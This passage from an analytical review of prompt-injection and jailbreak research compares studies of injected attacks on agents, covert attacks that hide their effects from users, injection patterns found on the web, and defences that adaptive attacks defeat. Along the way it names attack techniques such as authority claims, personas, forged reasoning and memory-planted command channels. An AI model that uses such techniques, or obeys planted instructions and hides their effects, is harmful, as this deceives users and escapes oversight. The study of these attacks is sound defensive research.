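The researchers chose requests for which the opposing page had already weakened the model's refusal, so the drop to 18% and 30% exaggerates the typical effect. They report using 50 such requests for each model, but elsewhere say that the pool of 100 contained only 26 and 28 for the two models. The measure is also crude because it counts "I" as the start of a refusal. Still, length alone would not explain why the relevant page had so much more effect than the unrelated one.

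Their explanation is that a relevant page brings up knowledge the model already has. In the cases they analysed, about 90% of the three-word sequences in the harmful answers did not appear on the page. Replacing each page with a 400-word summary reduced the rise in the mean score across six models from 0.92 to 0.58 points. A summary also leaves out details, so the shorter length may not be what caused the improvement.

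It is less clear whether refusal training fails because it consists of short chats. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues trained seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with normal answers, none of which involved a tool. Three of the models then opened pages for fewer harmful requests, by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while still opening at least 94% of pages for harmless ones. Training on short chats can therefore affect tool use. In the other four models, the training also reduced or disrupted ordinary tool use. The researchers trained each model only once, and they measured whether the models opened pages, not whether they refused after reading them. A more direct test would give two copies of a model the same refusal training, one in plain chats and the other with documents, and compare their answers.

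None of these experiments isolates the effect of asking a model to summarise or quote, because whenever the context included a relevant page, the prompt also instructed the model to base its answer on it. A further experiment could put a relevant page in the context and then make the forbidden request without mentioning the page. If refusals recovered, the instruction to work from a source would be the likely cause of the weakening. If they stayed weak, having text on the topic in the context would be enough to weaken them.

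### A control for injected jailbreaks

Researchers who compare an injected jailbreak with a bare question in chat can mistake the effect of the setting for the effect of the wording. PANDORA made this comparison, so its results include whatever effect harmless files would have had on refusals.

The error can be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that a jailbreak in a document gets unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B 12% of the time. An and colleagues measured a rate of 0.3% without documents, so the jailbreak seems to add 11.7 percentage points. But the rate is already 7.9% with safe documents, so the jailbreak would add only 4.1 points, and the presence of documents would account for nearly two-thirds of the apparent increase. A real study would need to use the same questions and prompts throughout.

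A complete experiment would change the setting, the source of the request and the wording one at a time:

| Who makes the forbidden request | Document | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The user | None | – |
| The user | Harmless, on the forbidden topic | The setting |
| The document | The same text plus the bare request | The source of the request |
| The document | The same text plus the request and a jailbreak | The jailbreak wording |

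In the last two rows, the user would ask for something ordinary, such as a summary. All three documents should be the same length, with neutral text filling the space that the jailbreak takes up in the last one. The second row gives a better estimate of r, the chance that a model doesn't refuse a plainly worded request, than a test in an empty chat would. But that estimate can't predict the third row's result, because a model may ignore a stranger's request that it would have considered from its user.

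The harmless document also has to be as closely related to the forbidden task as the attacker's document is. If the attacker's cover material is about travel expenses, to match a user's question, it might do little to weaken refusals of a request about explosives. A control document about explosives would then make the setting seem more important than it is.

Documents can also make a jailbreak less effective. An and colleagues optimised strings to jailbreak Llama-3-8B without retrieval, then added the same strings to users' questions in a RAG system. Most of the strings that had worked without retrieval failed. Strings optimised with documents in the prompt did better, but they often changed which documents the search returned, which lowered their success rate. We therefore can't predict how well a jailbreak will work alongside a harmless document by adding the document's separate effect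 to the jailbreak's success rate in chat.

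## How often do injected jailbreaks succeed, in tests and on the open web?

Few studies have measured how often injected jailbreaks succeed against recent models. Most tests of agents use permitted tasks, such as sending an email or deleting a file, so their success rates measure how often a model obeys injected instructions, but not how often it would do something forbidden. Field studies count text that sounds like a jailbreak even when a model had no reason to refuse the request.

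### Jailbreak methods turned on agents

Several programs search for jailbreaks automatically. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapts two of them to search for injections that take over an agent.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) automatically optimises strings, which here are placed before and after the attacker's request. It normally requires access to the model's internals. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) requires only the ability to send text to the target and read its responses. One language model writes several versions of the attack, another scores how far the target complied with each, and the first then revises the best ones.

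Hofer and colleagues ran both programs in AgentDojo, which simulates an office account, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. They used 80 pairs of tasks, each with one task from a user and one from an attacker. The attacker's tasks were actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. AgentDojo also checks that these tasks are achievable by giving them to an agent as ordinary user requests, so any agent that passes the check is allowed to do them. An attack succeeded only if the simulated accounts ended up as the attacker wanted.

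The researchers ran each search four times and tested each resulting injection six times:

| Attack | Qwen3-4B (small open model) | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, built for one pair of tasks | 23.0% | Under 1% |
| GCG, reusable across tasks | 24.1% | Under 1% |
| TAP, written for one pair of tasks | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, reusable across tasks | 45.2% | 4.7% |

Outsiders can't inspect GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, so the GCG results for it are for strings optimised on smaller models. In TAP, GPT-5 wrote the attacks and GPT-5-mini scored them. When GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks instead, the reusable ones succeeded only 10.7% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 0.4% on GPT-5.

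An attacker with several attempts would succeed more often than the average of 4.7% suggests. The reusable TAP injections worked at least once on 30% of the pairs, compared with about 14% for injections written for a single pair. Hofer and colleagues describe this measure as success within four attempts, but it must cover all 24 runs of each pair, because four runs with an average success rate of 4.7% could succeed on at most about 19% of the pairs. The researchers had developed the reusable injections on office, banking and Slack tasks, and none worked on GPT-5 in the travel simulation.

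Different wording worked on the two models. Claims of authority, such as a fake system alert, often worked on Qwen3-4B on the first try but mostly failed on GPT-5. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 made the attacker's action look like part of the user's task. In one, the user had asked about a bill, and the injected text resembled the bill's payment details. In another, the text presented deleting a file as a technical requirement for creating the calendar event the user wanted.

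This is consistent with the idea that jailbreak wording can hurt an attacker whose task the model already permits. GPT-5 did not generally refuse to delete files, so a fake alert wasn't needed to overcome a refusal and may have made the text more suspicious. The study doesn't isolate this effect, though, because the search changed many features of the text at once. GPT-5 also often asked the user for more details before acting, which stopped attacks that depended on it acting without the user's input.

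Even the highest success rate, 45.2%, is well below the 80% or more that papers often report for jailbreaks. Hofer and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of making an agent call the right tool with the right details. Their data give this some support, since only 52.3% of the attacks on Qwen3-4B that TAP's scoring model predicted would succeed actually did. In the other cases, the agent may have tried to follow the injection and made a mistake, or the scoring model may have scored the response incorrectly. The two sets of figures are also hard to compare because the jailbreak rates come from other models and count harmful text rather than completed actions.

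Refusal training also interfered with the attackers' software, which used GPT-5-mini to write injections. The model sometimes refused, and sometimes wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust it.

GCG strings worked poorly outside the family of models they were built on. The researchers tested attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B against seven other models. The attacks succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on three larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reusable strings succeeded 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

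The same barrier appeared in a large public competition. According to Hofer and colleagues, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) report 95 attacks from the competition that worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models. They also found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness across model families, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer. Neither finding distinguishes attacks that elicit forbidden content from attacks that trigger permitted actions. LLMail-Inject, the earlier competition, also gives no rate for injected jailbreaks, because its attackers only tried to make an email assistant send an email.

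### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

A success rate doesn't show whether the victim finds out about the attack. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, therefore divide the attack success rate (ASR) into two parts:

ASR = CSR + OSR

The covert success rate (CSR) covers successful attacks that leave no trace in the agent's final answer, and the overt success rate (OSR) covers those that are visible in it. Suppose a user asks how much they spent in March, and one of the transaction records contains an instruction to change the user's password. If the agent changes the password but reports only the March total, the attack is covert.

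Lee and colleagues also used AgentDojo, so the attackers' tasks were again permitted actions. They had GPT-4o judge whether the agent's final answer disclosed what had happened in each of 2,087 successful attacks. The agent returned to the user's task after finishing the attacker's in 67.7% of the covert cases, where the answer didn't disclose the attack, and stopped after the attacker's task in 70.9% of the overt cases, where it did. The researchers' explanation is that an agent's final answer mostly describes the last thing it did.

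They tested this by extending existing attacks with an instruction for the agent to return to the user's task. The addition raised the CSR by up to 23.7 percentage points. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, but the added text may also have made agents more likely to obey the injection in the first place, which would raise the CSR. The researchers' own attack combined the instruction with a false claim that the text came from the user. It had the highest CSR on all four models they tested, 3.8 to 12.0 percentage points above the best existing attack.

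An injected jailbreak can stay hidden from the user if the attacker wants a forbidden tool call, but not if the attacker wants to insult or mislead the user, because the user has to see the result.

### What web pages ask models to do

Most injections found on the open web ask for things a model would do for its own user. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They searched for 3,963 phrases associated with injections, then excluded harmless matches such as tutorials and news articles. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

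Two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections. The researchers sorted them by objective, and some had more than one:

| Objective | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or degrade its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
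| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive injections are requests for nonsense, such as random numbers. Only 32 of the 15,387, on eight pages, are meant to remove the model's restrictions. Another 157 contain commands, some of them for destructive actions such as deleting all the files on a computer. These commands are harder to classify as permitted or forbidden, since a coding agent may delete files for its user but refuse to wipe the whole disk.

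Site operators had added 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl data to their own sites. More than half of these were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. Another 17.6% were in content that people submit to a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. Many operators seem to have been defending their sites against automated data collection rather than attacking people who use AI assistants.

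Google searched Common Crawl too, with similar results. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, the company found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away and attempts to influence search results. The malicious injections were meant to make agents send credentials and other data to an email address, or delete files. These are also mostly actions an agent might perform for its user, depending on the data and the files. Google saw little sign of the more advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025.

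SecurityWeek reports that malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but gives no underlying counts, so the increase may represent a small number of cases. If Google counted pages, a single site could also have a large effect on the figure. Khodayari and colleagues, for example, found one template on 1,463 pages that belonged to two hosts.

Both searches looked for known patterns, so they could easily miss a jailbreak that was encoded or used unfamiliar wording. An archive like Common Crawl also doesn't include hostile text that a site shows only to AI agents.

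### Why the reported share of jailbreaks is so high

Two field studies report jailbreak wording in a large share of injections. Khodayari and colleagues found "jailbreak framing" in 43% of the injections they studied. In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, classified 85.2% of its web detections as "social engineering", which it counts as a jailbreak method. Both labels can apply even when the model would not have refused the request, so neither figure measures the share of injections that are jailbreaks.

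Unit 42 divides attack techniques into "prompt delivery methods", which determine how a page carries and hides the text, and "jailbreak methods", which determine how the attacker writes it to get past safeguards. Some safeguards are simple filters that search for suspicious phrases, so jailbreak methods include invisible characters, encoding, translation and splitting the text into pieces. They also include social engineering, such as developer-mode and "do anything now" personas, false urgency, claims of authority and requests presented as compliance checks.

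Unit 42 applies this broad label to all 12 cases it describes in detail. One is an instruction to print the same word five million times. Another is a footer on a betting site that claims to be the official one. Several are meant to make an agent spend money by donating, buying running shoes or sending $5,000 through PayPal, all things an agent with payment access might do for its user. The commands to destroy a database or crash a server come closest to forbidden tasks. Unit 42 doesn't say what share of the 85.2% used a persona.

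The definition in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* looks narrower, covering text that removes restrictions or turns on an unrestricted mode. The researchers checked the labels proposed by a classifier and kept 185 of the 289 templates it had flagged. Oddly, the label applies to 596 of the 598 injections that serve as traps for bots, and to 4,025 that ask for corrupted output, but to only 14 of the 32 that aim to remove the model's restrictions. This may be because an order to ignore earlier instructions often counted as removing restrictions.

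Personas in the stricter sense were rare. Khodayari and colleagues found role-play in 325 injections, about 2%, and attempts to change the model's identity in 95. That 2% is close to the share of scenario framing in the PIAtlas benchmarks, excluding BrowseSafe. The same study also found that 99% of injections try to replace the model's task, but this is less informative because many of its search phrases were orders to do that.

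Some of Unit 42's figures are inconsistent. Attempts to bypass AI content moderation are listed as 9.5% of detections in the text but 5.5% in the description of the accompanying chart. The higher figure is probably right, because the text ranks this objective third, and at 5.5% it would fall behind two others at 8.1%. The chart's shares also add up to 99.5% with the higher figure, but only 95.5% with the lower one. Prompts hidden in HTML attributes are listed as 19.8% in the text and 18.6% in the chart description. The text is again more likely to be correct, since its figure brings the total to exactly 100%. Unit 42 doesn't state how many pages the percentages are based on.

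Detecting an injection on a web page does not show that any model obeyed it. Unit 42's most elaborate case is a scam advertisement for "military glasses", on a site where one page contained 24 injection attempts. The hidden text was meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Approving advertisements is part of such a reviewer's job, so the attacker wanted a wrong decision rather than a forbidden kind of action. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working on a deployed reviewer. It ranks the severity of attacks by the attackers' goals because it has little information about which techniques succeed.

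### How often models followed injections from real pages

Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on 100 different injections, chosen randomly from those they had collected. They asked each model to summarise the pages containing the injections and supplied every page in four formats: plain text, HTML, the server's full response including headers, and a snapshot of the page as rendered in a browser. They read all 5,200 results and found that models had followed the injection in 81 (1.6%).

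| Models | Runs | Followed the injection | Pointed out the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium open models | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large open models | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed models | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

The often-quoted maximum of 8% (24 of 300 runs) is for small models reading plain text. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% each for HTML and snapshots, and 0.2% for full responses. The researchers think plain text is riskier because it removes signs that an instruction was hidden, such as the code that makes it invisible.

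The differences between formats are hard to interpret for two reasons. HTML and full responses were often too long for the model, and errors occurred in 20.3% and 25.8% of those runs, respectively. A model that produces no answer can't follow an injection, so these errors lower the apparent success rate without making the model more resistant. Converting a page to plain text also removes its HTTP headers, so some models may never have received the injection. The success rate for plain-text injections that did reach the model could therefore be higher than 3.9%.

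These rates are for a mix of injections that mostly ask for permitted tasks. The researchers don't break down the results by objective, and injections meant to remove a model's restrictions were so rare on the web that a random sample of 100 probably contained few of them. The 8% therefore doesn't estimate how often injected jailbreaks work. It also doesn't apply directly to agents, since the models only had to write a summary and couldn't use tools.

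In six runs, the model identified the malicious instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

An assistant that read random pages from the archive would encounter an injection on about eight pages per million. If it followed 0.6% of them, as the closed models did, it would obey one for about every 20 million pages it read. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only five successful runs and the search missed some injections. It also doesn't apply to targeted attacks, in which someone sends a poisoned email or document to a particular person.

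### What attackers did after getting in

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 prominent studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which of their seven stages each one included. The collection shows what attacks have achieved but not how often they succeed, because it has no systematic record of failures.

The survey equates privilege escalation with jailbreaking and lists some form of it for 33 of the 36 cases. Grouping the entries by their descriptions shows that most were not obviously jailbreaks:

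| Description of the privilege escalation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Bypassing a control | 12 |
| Overriding earlier instructions | 10 |
| Exploiting how tools, retrieval or approvals work | 6 |
| Obscuring the instructions | 2 |
| Role-play jailbreak | 2 |
| Disguising the meaning of a request | 1 |
| None | 3 |

"Bypassing a control" could refer to a restriction in the model or in the surrounding software. EchoLeak, the Copilot vulnerability that needed no jailbreak, appears in the third row because the application automatically mixed the attacker's email with other retrieved text. One of the two role-play cases is Cohen and colleagues' email worm. In the other, the attacker typed the prompt directly into the application.

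The survey lists harmful content as the outcome of only one case, a technique that disguises words as pictures made of text characters. It doesn't describe this technique as arriving through someone else's content, so it has no entry in which a stranger's text led a model to produce forbidden content. The usual outcomes are stolen data, code running on the victim's computer, and other misuse of tools. The model may have refused some of these tasks if its user had asked for them, but the survey doesn't record this.

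Of the 33 cases with privilege escalation, 17 achieved persistence, meaning that the hostile instructions remained available for later use. Eleven spread to another agent, application or user, or gained access to more of the system. Only two gave the attacker a channel for sending new instructions to the model. In one, from October 2024, instructions that the attack saved in ChatGPT's memory made it repeatedly check a GitHub page for new commands. In the other, from January 2026, Microsoft Copilot kept fetching new prompts from the attacker's server during a session.

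*Invitation Is All You Need*, an August 2025 study by Nassi and colleagues, shows how far an attack can go with permitted tasks. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation containing instructions for Google's assistant. The outcomes listed in a survey by Brodt and colleagues include control of smart-home devices and covert surveillance through Zoom video calls. A user could ask the assistant to operate a device or start a video call, so neither action is clearly forbidden. The survey mentions no abusive output, though its description is too short to rule that out, and it gives no success rate.

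The survey's table lists this attack's privilege escalation as "delayed tool invocation". The planted text makes the assistant wait to act until the user sends another message. This can bypass application safeguards that stop an agent from changing its plans immediately after reading untrusted text, and it doesn't require the model to abandon a refusal.

The survey's case-by-case table lists 22 attacks with four or more stages, of which 13 had four and nine had five. The abstract gives the total as at least 21, and the introduction as at least 15. Seven of the attacks in the table date from 2024 and 15 from 2025 or January 2026, so the introduction's figure seems to cover only the later period.

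The introduction also describes its 15 attacks as targeting production systems. This isn't true of all 22, because Cohen and colleagues ran their worm on applications they had written themselves.

The total depends heavily on how broadly the survey defines privilege escalation. If only the two role-play cases counted as jailbreaks, 13 of the 22 attacks with four or more stages would drop to three, leaving nine. Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have become more complex since 2023, when none had more than three stages. This is plausible, since products have gained memory and more tools that an attacker can use, but the survey covers only three cases from 2023. Brodt and colleagues also selected cases for their prominence, and researchers may be more likely to publish attacks that go further than earlier ones.

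## Does training against one attack protect against the other?

An injected jailbreak contains a request for a forbidden task and comes from a source the model shouldn't obey. Refusal training teaches the model to reject the task no matter who asks, and instruction-hierarchy training teaches it to ignore any instruction from that source. A model with both kinds of training therefore has two chances to stop the attack. The second chance helps less if the same texts defeat both kinds of training, and researchers have published very little that measures whether they do.

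### What each rule leaves open

Refusal training does nothing about injections that ask for permitted tasks, such as the email about the sales figures. Hierarchy training doesn't protect against a user who asks for help with a weapon, because users have the authority to give instructions.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper, write the hierarchy as a formula. They go through the roles from system to developer, user and tool. Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of responses that the higher roles still allow, and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies the instructions of role i:

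Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher one. If the system prompt doesn't mention weapons, the user's request doesn't conflict with any higher instruction, and a model following the formula alone would comply. The refusal has to come from refusal training or from a safety policy that the developer adds to the system prompt.

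Read literally, the formula also allows some injections. A page that tells an agent to email a stranger doesn't contradict the user's request for a summary, because the agent could do both. Guo and colleagues still count obeying such a page as a failure in their tests. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, the earlier OpenAI paper that proposed this training. Their stricter rule was that the model should ignore every instruction it encounters while browsing or using a tool.

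Siu and colleagues warn that a defence which checks only one security property is vulnerable to attacks that violate several. An injected jailbreak violates two, though this helps the defender. A perfect check on either the instruction's source or the requested task would stop it, but neither kind of training provides one.

### The arithmetic of two safeguards

Suppose that each safeguard fails on 5% of injected jailbreaks. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them, or one in 400. If exactly the same inputs defeat both, the joint rate is 5%, or one in 20, and the second safeguard adds nothing. For failure rates a and b with correlation ρ, the general formula is

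P(both fail) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))

With both rates at 5%, this becomes 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Both fail | Chance that the second fails when the first has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the joint failure rate.

A shared cause would make the two safeguards' failures much more strongly correlated. Suppose each safeguard fails on 5% of injected jailbreaks, and 4% of injected jailbreaks always defeat both because they imitate a trusted role so well. If the safeguards fail independently on the remaining 96%, both fail on about 4% of all injected jailbreaks, sixteen times the rate if all their failures were independent.

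Role confusion could be such a cause, depending on which role the model mistakes the text for. If it mistakes a web page for a user message, the hierarchy fails, but the model should still refuse, since it should refuse the forbidden task even when the user asks for it. If it mistakes the page for the system prompt or its own reasoning, both the hierarchy and the refusal can fail, because the text then seems to come from a trusted source and the model may also treat the task as already allowed.

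The forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested fits the second case because it worked both in chat and on web pages. But the requests differed between the two settings, so the results show a common weakness without giving a value for ρ.

Errors in the surrounding software could have a similar effect. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes hierarchy training as giving text under a privileged label more influence over the model. If a program mistakenly puts a stranger's text under that label, the training helps the attacker.

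The two safeguards' failures could also be negatively correlated, if jailbreak wording makes a hierarchy-trained model more likely to classify a document as suspicious. Both safeguards would then fail together on fewer than 0.25% of inputs.

### Hierarchy training and jailbreaks

Wallace and colleagues reported the first evidence that hierarchy training might help against jailbreaks. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. In one, they broke a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, gave the pieces to different roles, and trained the model to follow all of them. In the other, a lower-ranking message conflicted with a higher-ranking one, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking message. For web browsing, they used a second model, rewarded for confusing the first, to write injections into search results.

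The researchers deliberately left jailbreaks, and injections through any tool other than browsing, out of the training data to see whether the training would carry over. Resistance to both improved, and they report a rise of more than 30% for jailbreaks. General abilities were about the same as in a comparison model trained without the hierarchy examples. However, the trained model refused more harmless questions about its system prompt and more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

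Two details make it doubtful that the hierarchy itself produced the improvement on jailbreaks. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers put the test jailbreaks in the system message. If this is accurate, the attacks came from the role with the highest authority, and a model that had learned only the hierarchy would have had more reason to obey them. The training set also contained some jailbreak material. It included refusals for some messages that the model couldn't simply ignore, and Wallace and colleagues give the example of a user who assigns the model a well-known "do anything" persona.

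The model may instead have memorised the wording of attacks. This would explain why it became better at resisting jailbreaks in the system message, and why it refused harmless requests with the same wording.

Guo and colleagues ran a larger and more recent test on GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of responses that score well. Each task gave the model a simple rule in a system or developer message, such as keeping a PIN secret or answering only in JSON, a standard data format. An attacking model wrote a message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, then tested and revised it several times. A short program checked whether GPT-5-Mini had followed the rule. The researchers excluded jailbreaks because a program can't reliably judge whether an answer is harmful.

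| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Injections resisted, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Injections resisted, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Unsafe behaviour on safety tests | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Harmless variants of attack tasks handled correctly (TensorTrust) | 91% | 90% |
| Score on difficult science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

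The 0.7% figure for unsafe behaviour applies to the trained model with a written safety policy in its system prompt. Guo and colleagues compare this with the original model, with and without the same policy. The fall in unsafe behaviour may reflect transfer from hierarchy training to refusals, but they do not include the trained model without a policy, which would show whether refusal training itself had become stronger. They argue that a harmful user request conflicts with the policy in the system prompt, so a model that handles conflicts better also refuses more reliably.

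Tying a chatbot's ban on harmful tasks to its ranking of instruction sources is a practical way to protect it. But the ban on following a stranger's instructions depends on the same ranking, so an injected jailbreak could override both if the model mistook the page containing it for a system message.

The safety tests also consisted of difficult conversations typical of those in OpenAI's products, not jailbreaks. In another test, Tutor Jailbreak, the attacker only tries to get a tutoring bot to reveal the answer to a maths problem. The model's success rate at resisting rose from 96–97% to 99%, but this is little evidence of how well it would resist jailbreaks involving weapons or malware.

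Part of the gain can come from the model becoming more cautious. The full training set included harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, and the model was penalised for refusing them. When Guo and colleagues removed these requests, the safety score rose from 95.7% to 97.4%, but helpfulness fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. It isn't clear how the 95.7% score for the full training relates to the 0.7% rate of unsafe behaviour.

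Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models on tasks of the kind used in training. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model. When a second copy of the trained model checked each answer, they succeeded on 7.1%. The check therefore removed only about two-fifths of the successes, and with around 265 tasks in each condition, that difference could be due to chance.

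Later training sets also concentrate on conflicts between instructions. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes one, Hiera-Suite, that pairs system messages with user messages that agree or conflict with them. The paper adds its own examples, made from pairs of text-processing instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats violations near the top of the hierarchy as more severe. One of its stated rules is that tool outputs must not override the platform's safety rules, and a violation of that rule would closely resemble an injected jailbreak. However, the gains it reports over standard training methods are in resolving conflicts and refusing fewer harmless requests.

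### Tuning against injections alone

StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign train a model to separate instructions from data, without the intermediate ranks of a hierarchy. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, describe how the last two work. They start with an ordinary instruction and some data, such as a request for a recipe and the word "omelette", and add an unrelated instruction to the data. The preferred answer y⁺ responds to the real instruction, and the rejected answer y⁻ responds to the added one. Training then minimises

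L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)])

where x is the full input, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the model gives an answer during and before training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻ more than it originally did.

In SecAlign, the added instruction always came at the end of the data. Models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent was often the user's. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning and takes the example answers from the model itself. Chen and colleagues tested both on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta:

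| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, harmless injected instructions (SEP) | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Attack success, strings optimised against the model | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| User tasks completed without an attack, AgentDojo | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| User tasks completed without an attack, web navigation | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |

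SecAlign's 0% attack success rate in AgentDojo is weaker evidence of protection than it looks, because an agent that completes only 6.2% of its user's tasks has little chance of completing an attacker's. Meta-SecAlign's high task completion score is specific to this Llama model, which before tuning often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated the same calls.

None of these figures is for jailbreaks. *SecAlign* (2024) lists jailbreaks among the attacks its method cannot defend against. Chen and colleagues assume an honest user, so they leave jailbreaks out of scope. They also note that the simulated injections never include a harmful request that the model might refuse. The model therefore learns to ignore injected instructions without getting any practice at refusing harmful ones.

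Training on harmless questions might still protect against an injected jailbreak, because a rule about which sources to obey should apply to a forbidden request as well as to a question about yoga. The training did carry over to the tool actions in AgentDojo, which were not in the training data. But forbidden requests wrapped in jailbreak wording differ even more from the training examples, and Chen and colleagues did not test them.

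Tuning against injections could also weaken refusals. SecAlign's effect on agents shows that this kind of training can badly damage an ability it wasn't meant to change. A jailbreak test before and after the tuning would be easy to run, since Meta has published the weights of the tuned models.

### Refusal training and planted instructions

Evidence for transfer in the other direction is even weaker. Nawal and colleagues showed that refusal training in short chats can affect tool use, but the harmful requests in their experiment came from the user.

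Chen and colleagues' comparison tests of commercial models provide some indirect evidence. GPT-5 followed harmless injected instructions in 52.6% of the SEP cases, but it followed only 0.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo, where the attacker wants the agent to misuse a tool. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 74.6% and 2.3%. If these models had only learned to ignore instructions in data, both rates should be low, as they are for Meta-SecAlign (4.0% and 1.9%). They may instead be responding to the content of the request, in which case something like refusal is protecting them from injections.

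The gap has other possible explanations. An SEP case counts as a success if any of six versions of the attack works, while the AgentDojo figure is for one version, with the user's request repeated after the untrusted text. The companies may also have trained their models on attacks like those in AgentDojo, or run filters that outsiders can't see. Still, the comparison suggests that a low attack success rate on agent benchmarks is poor evidence that a model has learned to ignore instructions in untrusted text.

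### Published defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, including defences against jailbreaks and injections. They used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs around the defence and improves with feedback from the defended system. The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, and most had reported attack success rates near zero.

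| Defence | Type | Attack tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Optimised system prompt | Jailbreak | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreak | 100% |
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt wording | Injection | Over 95% each |
| StruQ | Training | Injection | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | Injection | 96% |
| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Separate classifier | Injection | Over 90% each |
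| PIGuard | Separate classifier | Injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test of the input | Injection | Over 80% |
| MELON | Second run for comparison | Injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The figures don't rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one on the benchmarks its developers had used. An attack on StruQ only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task. The AgentDojo results come from 80 pairs of tasks. More than 500 people also entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge.

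These rates assume a determined attacker with more computing power and more attempts than someone who plants a document usually has. Chen and colleagues, who revised their paper in 2026, accept that Meta-SecAlign remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. They point to newer work on training against such attacks, including OpenAI's GPT-Red.

The most important limit for injected jailbreaks, shown in the third column, is that Nasr and colleagues tested the two jailbreak defences only on HarmBench, where the user makes the harmful request, and the ten injection defences only on injection tasks. They did not test Circuit Breakers on an agent given a poisoned document, or Meta-SecAlign on a jailbreak.

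The results also change the meaning of the 5% in the earlier calculation. A failure rate of 5% describes a particular collection of attacks, and an adaptive attacker doesn't pick from the collection at random. Even if only 0.25% of candidate texts defeat both safeguards, 1,000 independent tries would find at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

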